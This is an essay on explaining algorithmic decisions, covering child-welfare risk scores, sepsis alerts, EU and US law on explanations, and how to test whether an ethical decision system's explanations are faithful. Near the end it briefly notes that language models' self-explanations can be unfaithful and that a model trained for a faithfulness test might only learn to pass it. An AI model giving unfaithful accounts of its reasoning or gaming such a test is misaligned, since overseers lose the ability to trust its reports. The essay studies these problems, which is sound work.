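Staff in Allegheny County sometimes followed the tool when they thought it was wrong. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and several workers felt there was a limit on how many they could make, although nobody had announced one. A supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to write a justification to override a mandatory message, which they found tedious, and they doubted that anybody used the justifications. Some had stopped sending feedback after receiving replies that only explained why the score was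 right.

Workers who distrusted the tool could still accept its wrong advice, which laboratory studies usually treat as a sign of too much trust. A better explanation of the score would not necessarily change this, though it might give them grounds for an override. Several workers wanted help justifying their decisions to the caseworkers who had to carry out the investigations without seeing the score.

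Staff could also misjudge the tool's influence on them, as readers of ChatGPT's moral advice did. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation. But Kawakami and colleagues, who observed screeners as well as interviewing them, saw the same screener switch from closing a case to investigating it because the score was high, although not high enough to trigger the mandatory message.

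### Explaining away disagreement

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score, and those teams were meant to look at it only after discussing the case. The score, from 1 to 20, again predicted removal from home within two years. A chart beside it showed the predicted removal rate for each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

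The teams discussed the score but never the percentages. They could easily have known that about two in three children with the highest score would stay at home, but nothing in the transcripts suggests that this affected a decision. They found middling scores useless, and one caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anybody questioned one. When a score differed from their view, caseworkers looked for a fault in the model. They suggested that it gave too much weight to old records, that a parent's drinking had affected the score, or that the model missed help the family was already getting. Some of these guesses were reasonable, since the model did not use the current report. But staff also wrongly thought that it used parents' criminal records.

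The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team switched from closing a case to investigating it, after scores of 16 and 20. The teams knew a camera was recording them. The tool was also new, so they may have become more or less receptive to it later.

This looks very different from the overreliance that many experiments find. One likely reason is that the teams had already reached a view, although experiments have had mixed results on whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. Professional experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the hospital clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment became less accurate when they were given advice from a biased model. Caseworkers also had other sources of information and were accountable for the result. But their scepticism was selective. If a team had wrongly decided to close a case and the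 model had wrongly given it a low score, nobody in these transcripts would have asked why the score was low.

### Which explanations screeners wanted

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built explanations for a similar model in a Colorado county. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led development of the Allegheny tool. The model used 461 facts about a family, and screening teams spent five to ten minutes on each case. In an early session that showed only the score, one team said it wished it knew how the model "got to the score".

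Thirteen screeners then tried several kinds of explanation on seven cases, with simulated data. After each case they said which had helped:

| Explanation | Helpful in |
|---|---|
| How much each factor raised or lowered this score (SHAP) | 91.8% of case analyses |
| Typical facts about past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| A "sandbox" for changing facts and seeing the new score | 16.4% |
| Which factors matter most to the model overall | none |

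The list of factors resembled screeners' usual practice of weighing "risk" factors against "protective" ones. The sandbox was less popular, although staff in Allegheny County had asked for something like it. Screeners in Colorado feared that people would read changes made in it as advice about what to do for the family, much as judges in an earlier experiment mistook hypothetical facts for real ones. The screeners thought the sandbox would be more useful for reviewing decisions afterwards.

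The preferred explanation could mislead too. MIT News gives the example of a child with three past referrals. If the average child in the database has more, the three referrals lower the score, and a screener may conclude that the model is broken. The model also used a child's exact age and age group as separate factors, so one could show a large contribution to the score and the other none. Zytek and colleagues combined such factors and cut the default list to ten factors.

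Screeners said that the list of factors sometimes increased their trust in the model and sometimes reduced it, but their most common reason for trusting it was that they agreed with its score. The study shows what screeners liked, but it had no group that saw the same cases without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved screeners' decisions or only supported decisions already made.

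### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used explained warnings on a much larger scale. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System monitors patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and shows clinicians why it has raised an alert. In 2022, Katharine Henry and colleagues published an analysis of two years of its use at five hospitals. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, so they did not simply accept the alerts. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert was confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotics ordered nearly two hours sooner than the others.

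The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed the clearest cases fastest. The effect of the explanation is harder to isolate, because clinicians received the alert and the reasons together. They could also have evaluated an alert without reading or using the reasons. In separate interviews, Henry's group found that clinicians could come to trust the system through experience with it and the endorsement of experts, without understanding machine learning in depth.

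Douglas County has randomised access to a score, and a hospital or agency could likewise randomise access to the explanation.

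## What people who are scored are told, and what the law requires

Caseworkers and clinicians can disregard a score, but the person it describes can only object to it. She knows her own circumstances better than they do, so she will recognise an old address or a debt she has repaid. But she cannot run the system herself, and the organisation that explains the score to her may want to defend it.

### A refused phone contract

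The main European judgment on such explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the assessment.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The company sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019, an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce that decision, although the company had told her nothing more. CK went to court again, and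 the Austrian judges asked the EU's highest court what the company had to disclose.

"Equal weighting" would be a poor explanation even if it were true. The same weights would apply to everybody, so a customer with a perfect score could have received the same explanation. CK couldn't tell from it how she did on each factor, or which of them lost her the contract.

The information may also have been false. The company sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. CK could see the contradiction because she knew about the refusal. If the company had sent her a low score that was false, she would have had no such clue.

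### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice ruled that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In effect, the explanation must be faithful, since a believable account of how credit scores usually arise would not meet this requirement. The explanation is mainly meant to let people use their rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it. CK must therefore be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its method is complicated.

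The judges held that disclosing a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to give CK the formula, her data, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value, so that she or somebody helping her could repeat the calculation. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account against other people's results. The judgment does not forbid any of this, but a company that gives a clear summary may not have to provide it.

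The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be short and faithful. Suppose the score is the average of four ratings out of 100 and the pass mark is 50. CK has 70 for age, 60 for sex, 40 for length of residence and 10 for address, so her score is 45. The company could tell her that an address rated 30 would have got her the contract. Unlike "equal weighting", this explanation is specific to her case. But a rating of 60 for length of residence would also have been enough, and a company that preferred not to discuss addresses could tell her only that.

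Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that objects to disclosure because it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

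This lets somebody other than the company compare the explanation with the formula, which matters because readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. But the comparison happens only if somebody pursues a case. CK won hers in 2019, and more than five years later the EU judges were still explaining what the company had to tell her.

### Decisions in which a person has the last word

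These GDPR rights concern decisions based solely on automated processing, so a credit agency could argue that they didn't apply to it because it only supplied a number and the lender decided. In December 2023, the same court closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The ruling may not help someone whose caseworker treats the score as one consideration among many.

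Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions made using AI, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, even if a human makes the decision. The list includes systems that assess borrowers, job applicants and people claiming benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

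Article 86 does not clearly give people a right to an explanation of the score. A benefits office could truthfully write that it gave moderate weight to a risk score of 6 and also considered the claimant's documents, without saying what produced the 6. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may not know how the score was produced. The European consumer group BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention challenges, although one of the Act's recitals describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights.

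It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, kept this date. It postponed three sections on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, also treats dates the amendments do not address as unchanged. On this reading, Article 86 already applies. But one of the postponed sections determines which systems count as high-risk, and it applies to the systems Article 86 covers only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk, so Article 86 does not require an explanation.

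If a system was already in use before the high-risk rules apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Someone turned down by a bank because of a model from 2025 may therefore never be able to use Article 86, unless the bank's supplier significantly redesigns the model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

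The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws, gives borrowers further rights. If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also respond and ask for a review. These rights apply even if only part of the check is automated. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments is not a credit agreement.

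### Reason codes in American credit refusals

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give applicants they refuse the specific reasons for the refusal. Lenders usually choose these from a list of standard phrases known as reason codes. Typical codes are "length of employment" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report".

The reasons lenders give must be the real ones, but they can be very brief. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant given the reason "length of employment" therefore learns that her time in the job mattered, but not what length the lender had on record, how many points she lost or how long would have been enough.

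The commentary also allows lenders to choose reasons in different ways. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. The invented example below has a pass mark of 50:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 19 | 24 |
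| Length of employment | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 40 | 51 | 56 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on length of employment when compared with people who just passed (by 8 points), and on recent credit applications when compared with all applicants (by 7 points). Both reasons accurately reflect how she was scored, but she sees neither the points nor the comparison group, so she can't tell how close other factors came to being the main reason. The results in a SHAP chart also depend on the comparison group.

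Another American law makes the notice more useful. If a refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Somebody who has always paid on time and reads "delinquent past or present credit obligations" has good reason to ask for the report. She can't identify the error from the code alone, but she can use it to decide where to look in the report, where she may find a stranger's unpaid loan.

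### Which errors people can find

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask when a counterfactual gives somebody grounds to challenge a decision. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds to demand that an organisation revoke its decision. To start a review, the information need only show a serious possibility of error.

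Helping someone contest a decision is different from recourse, which is help with getting a better result next time. "With one more internship, you would have got an interview" is recourse, and it assumes the refusal was right. The two purposes usually need different counterfactuals. Advice for next time should mention things people can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A company that sends only practical advice may therefore be withholding the most useful evidence against its decision.

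Huang and Grote examine three kinds of faulty decision, starting with discrimination. In one example, a system rejects a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with another year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. That gives him a strong case against the decision, but a program that searches for the smallest change needed to reverse it might report only the missing year of experience.

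Finding a change that would have reversed a rejection can take many attempts. A system might still reject somebody if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2^*n* − 1 combinations to change, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. A computer can try them all quickly, but the applicant can't make the company do so. If a model uses postcodes but not race, changing the applicant's race will have no effect, even where postcodes closely follow race.

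The second kind of faulty decision comes from a pattern that is sound in general but doesn't fit the person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation says the model would not predict this if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation is faithful to the model, but it doesn't mention how veganism, iron and fatigue are connected, so he can use it to challenge the prediction only if he already knows.

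The third kind involves mistakes in the data or the formula. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. A counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it states a limit that she knows she already meets. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct. This would not always expose the error, though they say it is guaranteed to, because her income and debts could both be right and the ratio still wrong. The bank would also have to show her the ratio. For this kind of mistake, the expert's proposal in CK's case was better than the counterfactual the judges suggested, because it included CK's value on each factor.

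Many of these difficulties arise because the organisation chooses which counterfactuals to provide. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, with help from a caseworker. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American whose personality test results led to job rejections and a discrimination lawsuit. They suggest he might not have realised that his bipolar disorder was relevant to the test, so a caseworker could have told him what to ask. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or work out private information. The proposal is untested, and caseworkers cost money. But people asking about themselves are less likely than the judges in an earlier experiment to mistake a hypothetical change for a fact.

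Somebody who finds no error may still ask why a factor should count. CK might learn that she was refused the contract because of her address, but not whether people at such addresses are more likely to leave a €10 bill unpaid, or whether it is fair to refuse her for that reason. The explanation that the EU judges described doesn't have to answer these questions of justification. Huang and Grote think that developers and authorities should answer them for the model as a whole, because ordinary people can't test a model's reliability. They also mention an opposing view, that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. CK would need both kinds of justification, because a model that is reliable overall can still treat her unfairly, and she can't judge the reasons in her own case without knowing how well they predict unpaid bills.

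### Explanations and the wish to appeal

An explanation can also make people less likely to challenge a decision. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

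| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release presents this as good news for courts. It may be, but the figures do not show whether the explanations deterred appeals against correct rulings or wrong ones. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of people appeal, whether their ruling is right or wrong. With explanations, 45% do. The courts then deal with 36 appeals against correct rulings instead of 48, which saves everybody time and money. But only 9 of the 20 people with wrong rulings appeal, instead of 12, so three more people live with a mistake even though trust has risen and appeals have fallen.

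The researchers found that respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People felt that a court that explained itself took them seriously. This fits earlier research on human decision-makers. *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions* (Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak, 2023) cites many studies in which people who felt fairly treated trusted legal authorities more and were less inclined to protest. Courteous treatment has value in itself, but if it explains most of the effect, a polite and unfaithful explanation might discourage appeals as effectively as a faithful one.

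How much this matters depends partly on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* compares theories of fair procedure and finds that they differ on why contestation is valuable. If appeals exist mainly to correct mistakes, an explanation does harm when it persuades someone to accept a wrong ruling. If a fair hearing also matters for the relationship between citizens and courts, a person who feels heard and decides not to appeal has gained something, even if the ruling was wrong.

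Researchers could resolve part of the ambiguity by putting a mistake in some of the imagined rulings, such as a criminal conviction the person doesn't have. A good explanation would make people less likely to appeal correct rulings and more likely to appeal faulty ones.

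## What an ethical decision system would have to show for its explanations to be faithful

Most readers can't compare an explanation with the system, so somebody else has to. They can do this only if the explanation contains claims that a test could disprove. An explanation of an ethical decision contains claims about a number, the facts behind it and moral values, and these three kinds of claim need different tests.

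### Requirements and tests

| The explanation must | Test | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| State the score's outcome, population, time span and error rate | Follow new patients from that population for that time | The outcome is clearly more or less common than stated |
| Name the facts that mattered most | Change each fact, named or not, and run the system again | A named fact has no effect, or an unnamed one has a larger effect |
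| Cite only principles that do work | Change each principle's weight and rerun many cases | No realistic change of weight alters any decision |
| Show the values overridden beside the values served | Use dilemmas in which people agree about what is at stake | One of the values at stake is missing |
| Separate factual estimates from value choices, and name who made each choice | Have people with opposed values rate the same patients | Their factual ratings differ systematically, or nobody knows who chose a weight |
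| Treat similar cases alike | Reword a case or change an irrelevant detail | The explanation changes although the computation did not |
| State what the system did not consider | Ask outsiders to list what matters before they see the system | An item on their list is neither an input nor a stated omission |

Suppose a system reports that 24% of patients like this one will need emergency treatment within a day. Among 200 new patients of this kind, about 48 should need it, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 36 or above 60. If 80 need it, the figure is wrong. The care robot's 63.1% can't be tested this way, because Dyoub and Lisi give no population, time span or error rate for it.

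Changing one fact at a time can miss a fact that mattered. In the revised version of fEDM+, the robot tries again now if either the risk or the long-term consequences are high. When both are high, changing only one leaves the advice the same, so a careless tester would conclude that neither matters. Testers therefore have to change facts in pairs as well. The Colorado child-welfare model has 461 facts, which make 106,030 pairs, too many to test without a computer.

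A principle does work if its weight can change what the system does. A simple rule with this property is to try again now if

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of serious harm within a day if the patient misses the dose, *h* is the weight given to that harm, and *c* is the weight given to pressing a competent patient who has refused. With *h* = 5 and *c* = 1, the robot tries again whenever the risk is above 20%. At a risk of 24%, the left side is 1.2, so a hospital that raised *c* to 1.3 would make the robot wait. The test does not require a change of weight to reverse every decision, since in a clear emergency no reasonable weight would. The principle labels in fEDM+ fail it because they never enter the decision at all.

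Naming who made a value choice matters because different people would choose differently. In their 2025 paper, Dyoub and Lisi suggest drawing up ethical guidelines with ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, technologists and the people who benefit from the technology. A patient might object to a threshold set by the hospital's lawyers but accept the same threshold if a panel that included patients had set it. fEDM+ counts as valid if, in every case, its output agrees well enough with at least one stakeholder's expectations. A patient told that experts validated the system would therefore still need to know whether its output matched the expectations of the clinician or the patient advocate.

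Similar cases can need different explanations. Patients with risks of 19% and 21% fall on either side of the threshold, and a faithful explanation has to make clear that a small difference decided the outcome. No system can list everything it ignores, but checking it against a list of considerations drawn up by outsiders is manageable. A comparison of this kind showed that fEDM+ ignored long-term consequences, though this method will miss anything the outsiders also overlook.

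### The patient's explanation, rewritten

The explanation below is an attempt to meet these requirements for the patient who refuses her medicine. The hospital, its records and the figures are invented.

> The advice is to try again now. Among adult patients on this ward who had the same ratings and missed this medicine, 24 in 100 needed emergency treatment within 24 hours. In a later check on 200 such patients, the figure was 26 in 100. The advice uses two ratings. A doctor rated the patient's illness 6 out of 10 this morning, and the robot rated her mental state 3 out of 10 (10 is best) from a conversation. The robot gets this rating badly wrong for about 1 patient in 10. If her mental state were 5 or better, the risk would be 14 in 100 and the advice would be to wait. Trying again now protects her health but puts pressure on a competent patient who has refused. The hospital ethics board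 decided in March 2026 that a risk above 20 in 100 justifies that pressure. The patient advocate wanted 30 in 100, which would mean waiting. The advice does not consider her reasons for refusing, any side effects, or the long-term effects of going without the medicine.

The explanation no longer includes the 63.1% or the principle scores. A nurse can now see what the patient would lose under the advice, and can reject the board's threshold without doubting the risk figure. If she has just had a cheerful conversation with the patient, she can also see that correcting one rating would reverse the advice.

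Testers could still check this explanation by changing the patient's age. If the risk doubled, the explanation would be unfaithful, because it doesn't mention age.

### A trial with planted errors

An explanation could pass all these tests and still help nobody. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) distinguish correct explanations from good ones as part of nine requirements for systems that explain themselves, which they distilled from earlier lists. An explanation is correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and good if it also measurably helps its readers to understand. They want both conditions in the definition of an explanation, so that false information would not count as one.

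They concede that complete correctness is hard to achieve for models of the surroundings. The care robot's designers could prove that its advice follows from the ratings, but not that the patient is depressed. A trial should also measure how well nurses tell good advice from bad, instead of how well they understand the explanation, because a nurse could understand the whole calculation and still accept advice based on a wrong assessment of the patient.

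In such a trial, each nurse would judge 30 written cases, six of them with a planted error that reverses the advice. The errors have to be factual, such as a wrong rating of the patient's mental state, since people disagree about which moral verdicts are wrong. Each case would also include what a nurse at the bedside would know, or nobody could spot the error. Every case would appear with the error for some nurses and without it for others, so that an unusually easy case couldn't distort the result. The errors should resemble the system's real mix, including some that the explanation doesn't reveal, because planting only errors that it reveals would make the explanation look better than it is.

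Researchers would randomly assign nurses to three groups. The first would see the advice alone, and the second would see the advice with its explanation. The third would see the same advice with an explanation taken from a different patient, to test whether the explanation's content matters. A sensible fourth group would see two-sided explanations, which looked promising in one small experiment.

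A rough formula for the number of nurses in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the improvement in discrimination that the trial should be able to detect and *s*² is the variance of one nurse's measured discrimination. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose nurses accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and their true discrimination varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then

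*s*² = (0.7 × 0.3) / 24 + (0.5 × 0.5) / 6 + 0.15² ≈ 0.073

The trial needs about 115 nurses per group, or 345 in all, to detect an improvement of 10 points, and four times as many to detect 5 points. With only four right and four wrong answers per person, as in the experiment on exam problems, it would need about 216 people per group to detect 10 points, and that experiment had about 25. The 15 points are a guess that a pilot study should replace.

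The explanation passes if nurses who see it are better at telling right advice from wrong than nurses who see the advice alone, by more than chance would explain. The researchers should also publish the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately, because nurses can improve on this test even while accepting more of the wrong advice.

### Rule bases and argumentation systems

A small rule base can meet most of the requirements if its designers give the principles real weights and tie the risk to recorded outcomes. Size is the main obstacle. With three categories per fact, two facts produce 9 combinations and ten produce 59,049. Dyoub and Lisi acknowledge this problem. They also propose using their framework to check a language model's responses and block those it rates as too risky. A rule trace could then explain why the framework blocked a response, but not why the language model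 produced it.

Argumentation systems are better suited to showing which values were overridden. They represent a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. In the basic version, an argument stands only if none of its attackers does. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a version that also ranks the values the arguments promote, so an attack fails if the argument it targets promotes a higher-ranked value. In the paper's example, a customer demands a refund from his bank for a payment he didn't authorise, and his claim promotes customer protection. The bank replies that it authenticated the payment correctly and isn't liable, which promotes fairness. The customer wins because customer protection is ranked first, but the bank would win if the court ranked fairness first.

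The ranking therefore affects who wins, and the bank's arguments stay in the network after the bank loses. But somebody has to decide which value each argument promotes, and that choice can also change the winner. Prajescu and Confalonieri consider argumentation the best kind of explanation for legal AI, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this in courts.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, including Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) separates facts from values more strictly. Principles are assumptions that other arguments can defeat, and only factual statements carry weights. The system works out several consistent solutions to a dilemma, and the user decides how serious a violation of a principle to accept. This meets the requirement to keep value choices separate and identify who made them, since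 the user makes them. The method suits a nurse who has time to choose, but not a robot alone with a patient at night, because the robot can't act on a list of options.

Language models can do the laborious work of writing the arguments. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, had one read clinical guidelines for an aggressive brain tumour, write arguments for and against each treatment, and give each argument a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combines the strengths. For an option with starting strength *s*, one supporting argument of strength *f* and one opposing argument of strength *g*, the result is

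*s* − *s* × (*g* − *f*) if the opposing argument is stronger

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (*f* − *g*) if the supporting argument is stronger

Suppose the option "try again now" starts with a score of 0.5. The danger of harm supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the patient's refusal opposes it with a strength of 0.8, so its final score is 0.4. If a nurse shows that the patient had misheard the question and the refusal's strength drops to 0.4, the final score becomes 0.6.

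Dejl and colleagues call the network a faithful explanation. It does show how the strengths lead to the recommendation, but it doesn't explain why the language model gave the refusal a strength of 0.8. Users can correct that number, and the correction, even if mistaken, then applies to every later case in which the same argument is relevant. In one test, correcting a single case substantially improved the recommendations overall.

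*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a system in which a slow component weighs moral arguments and a fast component, trained on the slow one's outputs, acts in real time. The slow component's arguments would faithfully explain a fast decision only if the fast component depended on the same considerations. Testers could check this by changing the same details of a case for both components and comparing how their outputs change.

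### Language models and statistical models

If a language model makes the decision itself, outsiders have to test its explanations case by case. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation mentions the secrecy if the verdict changes and leaves it out otherwise. A model trained to pass this test might only learn to recognise inserted words, so testers would need to try other kinds of change as well.

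Counterfactual self-explanations, the subject of *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), are easier to test because the model states which change to the case would alter its answer, and a tester can make that change and check whether the answer changes. Treating similar cases alike is harder for these models. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that different wording changed what models wrote about their own state, such as "I'm uncertain", even though the state itself had not changed.

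Outside tests also cannot rule out a small share of unfaithful explanations. If testers examine 300 randomly chosen explanations and find none unfaithful, up to about 1% could still be unfaithful (the upper end of a 95% interval). A hospital that relied on 10,000 explanations a year might then give its staff 100 unfaithful ones. If the system instead uses a readable formula, an auditor can check the computation once for all cases.

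A readable statistical model, such as a points score fitted to patient records, is the best source of the risk figure. Developers can compare its predictions with outcomes, and anyone can change a fact about the patient and recalculate the risk. The model contains no moral principles, so the value choices have to come from a separate rule, such as the threshold above. The rewritten explanation is meant for a system that combines the two.

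In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods of explaining opaque models against their interpretation of several articles of the Act. For Article 86, on explanations to people affected by a decision, SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1, and got full marks for faithfulness. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one based on published work. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

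SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that it did little better than guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP also can't show which ethical value was overridden or who set a threshold. The researchers who gave SHAP full marks gave a method for generating counterfactuals the lowest mark for stability, since it can produce different ones on different runs. This is a less serious flaw than it seems, because several different counterfactuals can all be true.

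### Trusting a system without understanding it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think this effort is largely misdirected. They argue that people can trust a reliable system with a good justification even if nobody understands how it works. Methods such as SHAP are meant to reveal the real causes of a decision but, in their view, fail to do so. They think somebody low on a transplant list deserves a moral reason for that place.

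They point out that people trust paracetamol because of the evidence and institutions behind it, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. Similarly, an appeals court assesses the reasons in a judge's opinion without investigating what actually led the judge to the decision. They also imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, open and otherwise fair, but cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less.

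The example does show that understanding isn't enough for trust. But people discover the absurd rule only because the algorithm is open. The rule affects so few patients that, if the system were opaque, outcome statistics might never reveal it.

Another example from Babic and colleagues shows that a justification can depend on causes. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. They accept that the policy may still be justified if the white patients are sicker, but probably not if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, the hospital has to know what caused the refusals. They make a similar exception for a judge who took a bribe.

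The comparison with paracetamol is a good argument for tolerating opacity in one part of the system, the risk estimate. A hospital can check a risk figure against what happens to patients, so a complex model could supply the 24 in 100 if it predicted better than a readable one. But no clinical trial could show that 20 in 100 is the right threshold for pressing a patient. The ethics board has to justify that threshold, and somebody has to confirm that the robot follows it. An explanation that names the board is consistent with Babic and colleagues' view that people, not machines, should do this moral reasoning.

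### Length, gaming and disclosure

The rewritten explanation has about 170 words, too many for a nurse with a dozen patients. Sovrano and colleagues read the AI Act as requiring short explanations for people affected by a decision and detailed ones in the developer's technical documentation. A hospital could keep the full text for auditors and anybody who asks, and show the nurse one line: "Try again now, unless the robot has misjudged her mental state (3 out of 10)." This line leaves out the values and the risk figure but keeps the fact the nurse can best check. The trial should then test this line, because nurses would read it instead of the full text.

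People can use an explanation of what would reverse the advice to manipulate it. A nurse who wants the robot to leave a patient alone could enter a mental state of 5, much as prison staff in Catalonia sometimes adjust one rating to offset another. The hospital could check for suspiciously many ratings of exactly 5. Designers can cheat too, for example by making a system mention every fact and principle so that it never omits one that mattered. Testers should also penalise mentions of facts that had no effect, and choose cases that the designers haven't seen.

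Some disclosures harm people as well as trade secrets. Naming the individuals who set a threshold might expose them to threats, so it is safer to name the board and publish its reasons. If a bedside screen displays "mental state: 3 out of 10", every visitor can see private information. The robot should show the rating only to staff and to the patient, who may be the first to notice if it is wrong.
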